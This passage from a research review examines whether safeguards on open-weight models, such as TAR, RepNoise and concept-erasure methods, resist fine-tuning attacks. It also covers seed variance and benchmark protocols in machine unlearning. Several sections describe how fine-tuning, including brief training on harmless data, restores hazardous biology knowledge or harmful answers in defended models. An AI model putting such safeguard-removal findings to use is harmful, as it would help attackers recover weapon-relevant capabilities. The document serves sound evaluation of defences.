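| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

For the last four rows, the team tested each model with and without the opening marker and kept the more favourable score.

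The second checkpoint fixed the fault and scored close to 25% on hazardous biology in every format Qi and colleagues tried, including the chat format with full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues report that they cleaned the data and kept the method and settings the same, so comparing the checkpoints is close to a controlled experiment. Chance could still have played a part because there was only one model on each side, but contamination is the most likely explanation for such a large change in the expected direction.

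The second checkpoint did worse on ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions with the help of GPT-4o and measured the perplexity of the models' answers, meaning how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicted the text. Garbled text usually has high perplexity. The perplexity of the second checkpoint's answers was more than four times that of the original model's, and it rose to 91.6 when the prompt included the opening marker. When asked "What is microbiology?", this checkpoint produced a string of code fragments and unrelated words in several languages.

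Perplexity measures fluency rather than accuracy, and it can be low for repetitive text, so the first checkpoint's perplexity of 5.0 does not prove that its answers were good. The contaminated data may have protected harmless biology along with the hazardous kind. If so, removing the protection for hazardous biology would also have removed it for harmless biology.

The second checkpoint was better in some other respects, since it could program a little and answered fewer harmful requests than the first. But both models did far worse than the original at school mathematics, a loss that does not show up in MMLU scores. Tamirisa and colleagues used MMLU to measure how much their biology safeguard had weakened the model's other abilities, and reported a drop from 67.3% to 54.7% on the subjects it was not meant to affect. Someone who had only those figures would expect a moderately weakened model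 and might suspect a failed rebuild on seeing 4.8% in mathematics. Because Qi and colleagues were using the released weights, the low score had to come from the TAR model itself or from their test.

### Seeds that had no effect

The second correction concerned the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote their code to shuffle the data with a seed the user could choose, but a sampler in the Hugging Face software they used for training on several GPUs replaced that seed with a default. People could therefore enter different seeds and still get the same order.

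The fault made the defence look more reliable than it was. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, and because of the fault, the original paper's test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred in those simulations.

Qi and colleagues noticed the sampler problem while running the code and avoided it by shuffling the data before it reached the sampler. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the same fault and corrected it. When they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders, they too found that the results varied. Without the correction, someone could have run the code with twenty seeds, found almost no variation, and concluded that chance hardly mattered. Checking that different seeds produce different data orders takes a few minutes and would catch this fault.

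In the fourth version of their paper, from February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues defend a narrower claim. They concede that robustness can vary at 1,000 steps but report that it holds for 500 steps across different orders and in nearly all their attacks. The new biology results cover 26 attacks, each repeated with three seeds and run for 500 steps by default. On average, the attacks raised TAR's score on hazardous biology from 28.1% to 35.2%. The same attacks raised the score of a model treated with RMU, an earlier unlearning method, from 31.2% to 64.9%.

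Resisting 500 steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement over RMU and well beyond the 64 steps of the attacks simulated in training, but it is only a tenth of the 5,000 steps originally claimed. Someone who can run 500 steps can usually run 1,000, so this resistance offers little protection against a determined attacker, though it may still matter when people fine-tune a model briefly for other purposes.

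Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. In the original biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two were of the kind that worked best. An average gives that kind little weight, but an attacker would choose it, so the worst result is more relevant to a safety claim. The revised paper still averages the results, but it also shows each attack separately and acknowledges that TAR is less robust to some of them.

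### What the released weights made possible

Because the model under test was fixed, Qi and colleagues could change one part of the evaluation at a time and attribute any difference in results to that part. For RepNoise, they found that 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack, although Rosati and colleagues had written that they always evaluated on unseen samples. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with non-overlapping data and their own training program, and found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models. The defence also failed when they used their program with the original data, so its failure did not depend on removing the overlap.

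Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise limits the damage from fine-tuning on harmless examples, but Qi and colleagues found that a small amount of such data largely restored the harmful behaviour. They also found that training a TAR model on data unrelated to weapons brought back much of its hazardous biology knowledge. The model could not have learned this from that data, so the knowledge must still have been in the released weights.

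If the critics had tested rebuilt models instead of the released weights, the original authors could have answered each of these findings by saying that the critics had trained the safeguard badly. For RepNoise, that reply would have been hard to dismiss because of the swapped symbols.

With released weights, testers can also identify exactly which model has a fault. The second TAR checkpoint, Lapis Labs' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Bio-v2*, is a separate set of files with its own name and history. Only the first checkpoint retains biology knowledge when prompted in chat format. If the team had silently replaced the old files under the old name, later testers could not have found the fault and might have concluded that Qi and colleagues had made a mistake. A paper that reports a score for "TAR" should therefore name the checkpoint.

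### Rebuilding TAR

Retraining TAR would have been a poor substitute for using the released weights. Tamirisa and colleagues trained it on eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and they recommend at least that much hardware to run the code. The training makes 750 updates, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. Qi and colleagues ran their TAR attacks on four GPUs for 1,000 steps at a time. The second checkpoint is a download of roughly 30 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but much easier than repeating the training.

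Someone who trains TAR with the corrected code and cleaned data should get a model similar to the second checkpoint, so they could not use it to check the results in the first paper. Recreating the first checkpoint would require the old code and the contaminated data, and even then a new run would not produce the same weights. The repository has also kept changing. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates one update to June 2025, eight months after the second checkpoint. Qi and colleagues recorded the exact revision of the code they used, so others can at least repeat the re-test.

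### Whether the method works when someone runs it again

Testing a released checkpoint cannot show whether the training procedure reliably produces models like it. Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 unless they stated otherwise, and reported that RepNoise is sensitive to its settings. Another seed might give a stronger or weaker defence. Qi and colleagues varied the attack across five runs but kept the same defence.

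The same limit applies to the failures. They refute the claims about those particular models, but supporters of a method can reply that a better-trained version would do better. They would have been right about TAR's hidden biology, but the corrected model showed the same variation between attack runs.

Outsiders cannot reproduce some of TAR's results, either by testing released weights or by re-running the code. Tamirisa and colleagues report safeguards for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but Qi and colleagues found a released checkpoint only for biology. The forget set for chemistry is private, so outsiders cannot rebuild that model with the original data. The reported fall in hazardous chemistry knowledge, from 47.8% to 28.4%, therefore rests on Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests.

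Other researchers have since used eight unlearning methods, including RepNoise and TAR, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and published the resulting models on Hugging Face as the LLM GAT collection. Their use of RepNoise is an adaptation, because Rosati and colleagues built their main model from Llama 2 and targeted harmful answers in general. A weak result from the new RepNoise model could come from the change of base model or target, so it would be little evidence about the original. The collection's TAR model has the same base model and subject as the original work, so a tester can compare it directly with the two official checkpoints.

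Running the method again is hardly practical for some safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* removed text about hazardous biology from the training data and trained several models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each. It reports that they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Repeating that work means repeating the main training of a language model, so most outside tests of the claim will depend on whatever weights its team releases.

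## Experiments on how much repeated runs differ

Qi and colleagues repeated each attack on RepNoise and TAR five times but kept the defended model fixed, so the differences they saw came from the attack. Someone who rebuilds an erased model also repeats the erasure, and chance can affect the score at three stages. Erasure training shuffles data or draws random noise, so each run ends in different weights. Generating the images or text adds more randomness. A later test, such as a fine-tuning attack, often involves another random training run.

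A single score combines all of these sources of variation. Separating them requires repeating one stage while holding the others fixed, which few experiments do. If the tester also had to rebuild the model that the erasure starts from, as with MDU on TOFU, that training adds another source.

### Starting models and unlearning runs

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, separated the effect of the starting model from that of the unlearning. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, from scratch with 75 seeds, then ran unlearning ten times on each resulting model, which gave 750 unlearned models for each method and forgotten class. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and CIFAR-20, which groups the same classes into 20 broader ones. The task was to remove either a whole class or one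 of the narrower classes within a broad one. These models classify images rather than generate them, so the results are only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion.

Lanyon and colleagues call the seed for the starting model the training seed and the seed for the erasure the unlearning seed. The variance of a score is the sum of two parts, $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$. If a team uses $I$ starting models and unlearns each one $J$ times, the variance of the average score is

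$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Raising $J$ shrinks only the second term. A hundred unlearning runs from one starting model will measure the method's effect on that model very precisely, but may be little help in predicting its effect on another model.

The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on the forgotten class, in percentage points. Each value is the square root of an average variance that Lanyon and colleagues report.

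| Method | Whole class: between starting models | Whole class: between unlearning runs | Narrow class: between starting models | Narrow class: between unlearning runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| SSD, corrected code | 21.3 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 |

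The columns for unlearning runs are the relevant ones for someone who re-runs an erasure on the same base model as the original paper. The difference between two UNSIR runs from the same starting model would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a gap of that size would not be unusual. For Bad Teacher on a whole class, the standard deviation would be about 2 points. Variation between starting models doesn't affect people who erase a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they all start from the same weights, but it does matter for the MDU re-run by Garber and Tirer.

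Lanyon and colleagues conclude that the training seed usually matters more than the unlearning seed, and their results support this for most methods but not all. They acknowledge that when the task was to forget a narrow class, Random Labels and Bad Teacher varied more between unlearning runs than between starting models. The variance also differed widely between classes. For corrected SSD on whole classes, the variance between starting models averaged 455, with a standard deviation of 529 across classes.

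Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the data to be forgotten than for the rest. It uses no randomness, so repeated runs from one starting model should give identical results. With the corrected code they did, but scores from different starting models varied by more than 20 points. Identical results across runs therefore don't show that a method works reliably on other models. The same is true of UCE, which also computes its result directly.

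The original SSD code varied between runs because of a bug in how it measured each weight's importance. It averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring them, when it should have squared each example's gradient and then averaged the squares. The result therefore depended on how the seed grouped the examples into batches.

Lanyon and colleagues write that their correction made the method more stable across starting models. This is true of accuracy on the retained classes, but on the forgotten classes the standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 21.3 points. They kept the old settings and note that the corrected version needs tuning. Someone who fixes a bug in released erasure code could easily have the same problem, because the code's developers chose their settings with the bug in place.

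Their main recommendation is to use several training seeds. For a fixed computing budget, they give a formula for the number of unlearning runs per starting model:

$$J = \left\lceil\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}\;\right\rceil,$$

where $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ are the costs of one training run and one unlearning run with its evaluation. More unlearning runs make sense when they are cheap or vary a lot.

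Precise estimates require many runs. Bad Teacher needs 12 starting models on average, with four unlearning runs each, to give a 95% interval two percentage points wide on whole-class forgetting. UNSIR needs 184 starting models and corrected SSD needs 1,749, far more than the 75 in the study. For methods this variable, reporting the spread from a few runs is more realistic than trying to eliminate it.

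The team also ran a small experiment on language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU with five training seeds, which took about ten minutes per model, and unlearned each model once. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the scores covered nearly the whole possible range. With only one unlearning run per model, the experiment can't show how much of the spread came from the starting model. Part of it may come from the measure, because one of the two scores, "forget quality", is a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten data. P-values can vary widely even when the two models behave alike.

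### Why earlier training changes what unlearning does

Starting models can differ in the order in which they learned the same material, as well as in seed. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied models that differ in this order in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. A common goal of unlearning is retrain equivalence, meaning that the unlearned model makes nearly the same predictions as a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one unlearning procedure cannot achieve this for both of two models with different training histories.

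The proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down. Two models learn datasets A and B in opposite orders, and each stage of training keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them. The models therefore end with slightly different weights, $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$. Both then unlearn by gradient ascent, which raises the error on the forget set. If $X$ holds the inputs of the $k$ forget examples, $y$ their correct answers and $\eta$ the step size, each step is

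$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^T(X\theta_{t-1} - y).$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps, then

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^TX\right)^t\Delta_0.$$

Each unlearning step multiplies the difference between the models in the directions that the forget examples involve, and leaves it unchanged in all others. If the factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps. The gap between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially too, so at most one of the models can stay close to the retrained model.

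This part of the argument doesn't depend on what caused the initial difference. Two models trained in the same order with different seeds would diverge in the same way.

The theorem covers only procedures that use gradients from the forget set alone and ignore the model's history. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use a retain set, which include many practical ones. ESD and UCE move the model towards a target computed from the original weights, whereas gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The proof therefore doesn't show that repeated ESD runs must diverge.

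To see whether the order of training stages matters in real language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each model in four stages, on following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other stages kept their order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals with three methods: gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

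Models that learned the refusals last were usually slowest to forget them. For the smallest Llama model under gradient ascent, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 0.18 when the refusals came last and by 5.3 to 7.9 otherwise. Yu and colleagues count one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their table contains two, both with SimNPO on Qwen models. The training order also affected other abilities. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model under gradient ascent, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the best and worst orders.

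A likely reason for the slow start is that a model is most certain of what it learned last, and gradients nearly vanish for near-certain answers, as they do with MDU's loss. Later training on other material makes the model less certain. This can't be the full explanation, because some Llama models began with almost identical predictions and still diverged.

In most of these experiments, Yu and colleagues ran each order only once, so some of the apparent effect of order may be chance. They checked this by repeating the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The 95% intervals around the average log probability of a refusal were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then widened steadily, as the theorem predicts for small initial differences. The measure may exaggerate this widening, though. Log probability has no lower limit, so two models can move far apart on this scale even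 when neither would ever produce the refusal.

The order of training can also determine whether an erased model passes a test. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two ways of agreeing to an unsafe request and one way of refusing, once in each of the six possible orders, and then made it unlearn one of the agreeing phrases. In four orders, only that phrase became unlikely. In the two where the model had learned that phrase first, the other agreeing phrase became unlikely too. Someone who rebuilt only one of these models could conclude that the method removes a meaning or that it removes only a wording, depending on the order. With only one run per order, the pattern still needs to be replicated.

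### A method with little spread

EMDU, which Garber and Tirer proposed as an improvement on MDU, gave much steadier results. They ran it on TOFU with three unlearning seeds and a new generation seed for each run, always from the same starting model. The variation between runs therefore reflects both erasure training and text generation.

| Model | Forget score (Rouge-L) | Retain score (Rouge-L) |
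| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 0.027 ± 0.005 | 0.794 ± 0.008 |
| Dream | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.857 ± 0.018 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. With three runs, the 95% interval for LLaDA's average forget score is about 0.015 to 0.039. MDU's score of 0.113 is well outside this interval, but it comes from a single run.

The forget scores are steady partly because they have little room to vary. After EMDU, Dream gives an empty answer to 99% of the forget questions, and an empty answer always scores zero. The retain scores are better evidence of stability because they are far from both ends of the scale.

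Changing the generation settings had a larger effect than changing the seeds. Across the six combinations of answer length and steps that Garber and Tirer also tried with MDU, the retain score of one EMDU model of LLaDA ranged from 0.769 to 0.852, a spread about ten times the standard deviation between seeds. A team could rebuild this model closely and still miss the published score if it generated shorter answers.

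### What the spreads for image models measure

Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation "across runs" for almost every score in their tests of erased image models. After a search for inputs that bring the concept back, for example, accuracy on the erased concept was 71.2 ± 2.3% for UCE and 31.8 ± 3.6% for ESD-u. The paper doesn't describe repeating any erasure training, so these deviations may not measure how much repeated erasures differ. It describes 13 concepts, one training recipe per method with a few exceptions, and many prompts with different generation seeds.

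The ± figures for accuracy are also too small to be standard deviations between concepts. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, the unerased model's very low score on cassette players alone pushes the standard deviation between objects above 20 points, but Lu and colleagues give 77.7 ± 1.5% for the unerased model in one of their tests. The figures can't be standard deviations between single images either. Each image either shows the concept or doesn't, so at an accuracy of 71% the standard deviation would be about 45 points.

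These standard deviations are close to what chance would produce between batches of a few hundred images, so they most likely reflect variation in image generation. The paper also reports a similarity score from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The standard deviations of that score are mostly between 2 and 4 points and could plausibly describe variation between images or between concepts. Neither set of standard deviations shows how much two ESD runs would differ.

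A direct measurement would be fairly simple. Someone could run ESD several times on one concept, generate images from every erased model with the same prompts and generation seeds, and compare the scores. For a model that shows the concept in a proportion $p$ of $n$ images, chance in generation alone gives a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 images and $p=0.5$, the standard deviation expected from image sampling alone is 2.2 percentage points. If the models' scores had a much larger standard deviation, differences between the erasure runs would be the likely cause.

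The choice of test affects the measured results far more than random variation in image generation does. The same ESD-u models produced the erased concept in 1.0% of images with ordinary prompts, 16.6% with adversarial prompts and 31.8% after the input search.

### Learning rate and training length

Small differences in settings can matter as much as a change of seed, but the effect depends on how far the erasure has progressed. On LLaDA, for example, MDU started slowly and later levelled off. The share of forget words that the model still predicted with near certainty fell by about 19 percentage points between the first and second epochs, but hardly changed after the sixth. With the reversed loss that Garber and Tirer propose, the share was already down to 15.9% after two epochs. A re-run that stops one epoch too early could therefore be badly wrong or almost exactly right, and recording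 this share throughout training would show which.

Image methods also differ in how much extra training changes the model. Lu and colleagues applied each method at increasing strengths and used CLIP to measure how far the images moved from the original model's. With ESD, the movement slowed as the strength increased. It continued at a steadier rate with gradient ascent and with task vectors, a method that fine-tunes a model towards the concept and then shifts the original weights the opposite way. An error in training length should therefore matter less for ESD once most of the erasure is done.

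Gradient ascent also needed different settings for different concepts. Lu and colleagues used 60 steps for most concepts but only 10 for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks, explaining that long training damages the model's general ability. Someone who used the usual 60 steps for every concept would get different models for those two.

Yu and colleagues tried NPO at three other learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, and models with different training histories still diverged. At the highest rate, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model that had learned the refusals last was the slowest to forget them, yet lost the most other knowledge. If a rebuilt model forgets too little, raising the learning rate may therefore damage it without fixing the problem.

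### How one run can reverse a ranking

A comparison of defences against harmful fine-tuning can depend heavily on a single run. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested RepNoise against their own defence, BECON, by fine-tuning protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions. After 20 epochs, a moderation model judged 15.74% of answers harmful with RepNoise and 27.47% with BECON. RepNoise appears better by almost 12 points, but the table has only one figure for each defence and training length, with no measure of spread.

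Suppose, purely for illustration, that two more runs of RepNoise with new seeds gave 44.35 and 36.91. The mean of the three scores would be

$$\bar{x} = \frac{15.74 + 44.35 + 36.91}{3} = 32.33,$$

and the standard deviation would be

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(-16.59)^2 + 12.02^2 + 4.58^2}{2}} = 14.84.$$

For three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, which gives

$$32.33 \pm 4.30\times\frac{14.84}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 32.3 \pm 36.9,$$

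or roughly −5 to 69. A percentage can't be negative, so the lower end mainly shows how little three such runs can establish.

BECON would beat RepNoise by about 5 points on the average of the three runs, but RepNoise wins by 12 on the first run alone. If RepNoise's scores followed a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, a single run would beat BECON's 27.47 about 37% of the time. This treats BECON's score as fixed, although it would also vary between runs. Narrowing the interval for RepNoise to 5 points either side of the mean would take about 34 runs.

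The meaning of such a spread depends on what the seeds changed. If each seed trained a new RepNoise model, the spread would show how much rebuilt defences differ. If the seeds changed only the fine-tuning attack, it would show how much the attack's results vary by chance, and one rebuilt defence might be as good as another. Changing only the seed for generating answers should have a much smaller effect, about 2 points for 500 answers. If a paper reports "three seeds" without naming the stage, readers can't tell which interpretation applies.

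Swings this large are plausible for RepNoise, because its protection can collapse abruptly as the attack gets stronger. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, its score rose from 15.74 after 20 epochs to 43.35 after 50. In a separate series, it was 9.63 at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and 54.51 at $10^{-4}$. Near such a threshold, a small difference between runs could determine whether the defence works. In the same series, BECON's protection failed at a lower learning rate, with a score of 34.33 at $5\times10^{-5}$, but BECON did better than RepNoise at the two lowest learning rates and at $10^{-4}$. The ranking therefore depends on the attacker's settings even without random variation between runs, and averaging over seeds at one learning rate would not reveal this.

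## Benchmarks that retrain every method, and the same method across papers

A ranking of methods can change because of random variation, but also because papers use different settings and base models and count results differently. A benchmark study rebuilds every method under one protocol, which makes the scores easier to compare.

Three such studies cover image models. *UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tested nine methods on artistic styles and objects. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench to measure how much five methods damage concepts close to the erased one, such as tigers when the target is cats. For language models, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna,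 Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors.

| Benchmark | Code | Main changes | Settings | Erased models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnlearnCanvas | Original authors' repositories | New base model, substitutes, captions and images | Authors' settings for some methods, a search for others | No release mentioned |
| Chen and colleagues' toolkit | One public toolkit | Shared lists of target words and shared training images | From the original papers | No release mentioned |
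| EraseBench | Source not stated | Empty prompt as the substitute | "Default and best-reported" | No release mentioned |
| OpenUnlearning | Methods rewritten in one framework | New starting models, reworded test questions | A search for every method | Released |

### How much UnlearnCanvas changed

Zhang and colleagues made their dataset by running 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 objects, through 60 artistic filters. Every image has a style label and an object label, so they could check whether erasing a style also damages objects. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images for 20,000 steps, then used each method to erase 50 of the styles and all 20 objects, one at a time.

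The new base model made scoring much more reliable. A classifier recognised the intended style in 98.8% of its images, compared with 41.2% when the team tried the same thing with real artists' paintings. But no released checkpoint could fit the new model, so every run in the benchmark was an adapted run, even where the code stayed the same.

Several methods also needed new inputs. For UCE, Zhang and colleagues redirected each concept to the next name in alphabetical order. Going by their list of objects, this redirects "human" to "jellyfish" and "sandwiches" to "sea". For Forget-Me-Not, they picked 20 images of each concept at random, spent 500 steps learning an embedding from them and then 100 steps erasing it. On the advice of the ESD team, they used ESD-x, the variant for styles, but applied it to objects too. They left out Selective Amnesia because it took too much computation.

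The change to Ablating Concepts may be the most consequential. The original method used ChatGPT captions about a broader anchor concept. Zhang and colleagues also used ChatGPT, but they say each caption was a one-sentence description of "the unlearning target". Taken literally, this would train the model to match the unwanted concept to itself. The method did leave the concept recognisable in 39% of images after style erasure and 53% after object erasure, among the weakest results in the benchmark. The paper's wording may just be careless, but a reader can't treat those scores as a fair test of the original method without checking the captions.

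Zhang and colleagues tuned some methods more than others. They searched a grid of settings for Forget-Me-Not and for SalUn, a method that finds the weights most sensitive to a concept and retrains only those. They also adjusted the learning rate and number of epochs for two other methods, settling on five epochs for EraseDiff and two for Scissorhands. For ESD, they used the settings from its own paper.

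SalUn had one of the best balances between erasing and preserving, but the benchmark compares a tuned SalUn with an untuned ESD, on a base model that was new to both. Four of SalUn's six developers also co-wrote the benchmark, so they presumably knew how to tune the method. They didn't necessarily favour it, and Forget-Me-Not did badly on objects even though it was tuned too.

The study took about 60,000 GPU-hours, so few teams could repeat it. Eight methods produce an erased model or adapter that can be saved, so across 70 concepts there should be about 560 of them. The release statement covers the dataset, the benchmark and the code.

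### Default settings still leave choices

Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with settings from the original papers, which seems closer to an as-is run, but they still had to choose what each method should erase. In their main comparison, they gave every text-based method the same 14 target words, including "nudity", "seductive", "blood" and "distorted face".

With this list, ESD-u removed only 6.40% of the unsafe images for the I2P prompts. When Chen and colleagues targeted "nudity" alone, it removed 72.11% of the images showing nudity. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first also counts violence and horror, which ESD-u handled badly even when it targeted them separately. But nudity appeared in more than a third of the I2P images that human annotators judged unsafe, so targeting the whole list probably also made ESD-u worse at erasing nudity. ESD's developers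 had not claimed that it could erase 14 concepts at once.

Smaller changes to the list of words also matter. Chen and colleagues erased nudity twice, once with the word "nudity" and once with "nudity, sex, seductive, genitalia". The table gives the share of nudity images each method removed for the I2P prompts.

| Method | One word | Four words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvUnlearn | 81.64% | 72.11% |
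| ESD-u | 72.11% | 64.00% |
| UCE | 48.58% | 64.60% |
| ESD-x | 48.48% | 42.19% |
| SPM | 6.19% | 7.91% |

ESD-u beats UCE by more than 23 points with one word and loses by less than a point with four. The extra words made both versions of ESD worse but helped UCE, perhaps because UCE redirects only the words it receives.

SPM's low scores have a different cause. SPM is a small add-on to the model that has less effect on prompts whose meaning is far from the erased concept. Many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it, so they are a hard test for a method designed to leave unrelated prompts alone.

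For methods that learn from pictures, the ranking can depend on how many pictures they are given. SalUn removed 24.75% of nudity images after training on 20 pictures, 80.93% after 200 and 97.06% after 1,000, while Ablating Concepts removed between 46% and 48% throughout. No default setting specifies how many pictures a benchmark should supply.

Amara and colleagues kept the default lists of concepts to preserve and used an empty prompt wherever a method needed a substitute. When they erased "cat" and added related animals such as tigers and panthers to the preserve list, images of those animals improved, but cats gradually came back. Leaving the list empty would therefore give a higher erasure score but do more damage to images of related animals.

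Even the phrase "default settings" seems to mean different things. The benchmarks report how long it took to erase one concept.

| Method | UnlearnCanvas, RTX A6000 | Chen and colleagues' toolkit, A100 | EraseBench, A100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 103 minutes | 7 minutes | 53 minutes |
| UCE | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| AdvUnlearn | Not tested | 605 minutes | 66 minutes |

EraseBench and the toolkit used the same base model and the same type of GPU, although with different amounts of memory. ESD took about seven times as long in EraseBench as in the toolkit, but AdvUnlearn took about nine times as long in the toolkit. GPU speed alone can't explain this, because a faster GPU would have shortened both methods' runs. The teams may have timed the runs differently, but it seems more likely that they used different numbers of training updates. If so, at least one team's "ESD"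 does not follow the recipe in the original paper.

### Equal tuning in OpenUnlearning

Dorna and colleagues rewrote the methods in a single framework. They had found, for example, that NPO used one formula in the code for TOFU and another in the code for a different benchmark. A single version prevents such inconsistencies, though a mistake in it would affect everyone who uses the framework. They also fine-tuned new starting models from Llama 3, because users had trouble with the original ones, and ran the comparison on the smallest, which has a billion parameters.

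Dorna and colleagues report running 27 tuning trials for each method to make the comparison fair. However, their printed lists of settings contain 27 combinations for only five of the eight methods. They contain 24 for SimNPO and 20 for each of the other two, one of which is gradient difference. The tuning is still far more equal across methods than in UnlearnCanvas.

Even with equal effort, the comparison depends on which score the team chose to tune for. They used the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which is low if either is low. The final ranking also included privacy, which measures how closely the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the forget set. They left privacy out of the tuning because developers don't normally have such a model to compare with.

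| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Never saw the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

(The figures without privacy for SimNPO, RMU and the model in the last row follow from their forgetting and utility scores.)

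Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't, while SimNPO falls from first to sixth when privacy is removed. Without privacy, the model that never saw the forget set scores below six of the eight methods, even though it is the ideal result of unlearning. This happens because a model can raise its score by doing worse on the forgotten questions than a model that never learned the answers. Gradient difference did best on the score that Dorna and colleagues used for tuning, so its low privacy result may partly reflect the settings they chose with that score. A gentler setting might have ranked higher overall.

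Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ranking procedure matters, and they released more than 450 checkpoints. About 400 are unlearned models, and most of the rest are controls for testing the metrics. Anyone who disagrees with the score can therefore apply another one without retraining, whereas with the three image benchmarks they would have to rebuild the models first.

### What a common protocol can compare

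Retraining every method under the same protocol removes many differences that would confuse the comparison. But the conditions then differ from those in which each method's developers reported success, more for some methods than for others. This favors methods with few components and those whose developers used the benchmark's base model and concepts. A poor score therefore doesn't show that the original result failed to reproduce, because testing that would require the original conditions.

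The protocol can strongly affect how ESD and UCE rank. UnlearnCanvas and EraseBench both measure how often a classifier still recognises an erased object, and how often it recognises other objects that should not have been erased.

| Benchmark | Method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnlearnCanvas | ESD | 7.9% | 55.8% |
| UnlearnCanvas | UCE | 5.7% | 39.4% |
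| EraseBench | ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| EraseBench | UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% |

In EraseBench, UCE erases less than ESD and does much less damage. In UnlearnCanvas, it erases slightly more than ESD and damages the remaining objects more than any other method does. Other styles also survive UCE better than ESD in EraseBench, but worse in UnlearnCanvas.

EraseBench deliberately picks objects that resemble the erased one, so UCE's damage should have looked worse there, but it looked better. A more plausible cause is the difference in destinations, meaning what each erased word is redirected to. Redirecting a word to an empty prompt is a smaller change than turning humans into jellyfish. The UnlearnCanvas base model may also respond differently to such edits. The two benchmarks rank ESD and UCE in opposite orders on side effects, so the better guide for choosing between them is the benchmark whose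 base model and destinations are closest to the intended use.

### Van Gogh's style

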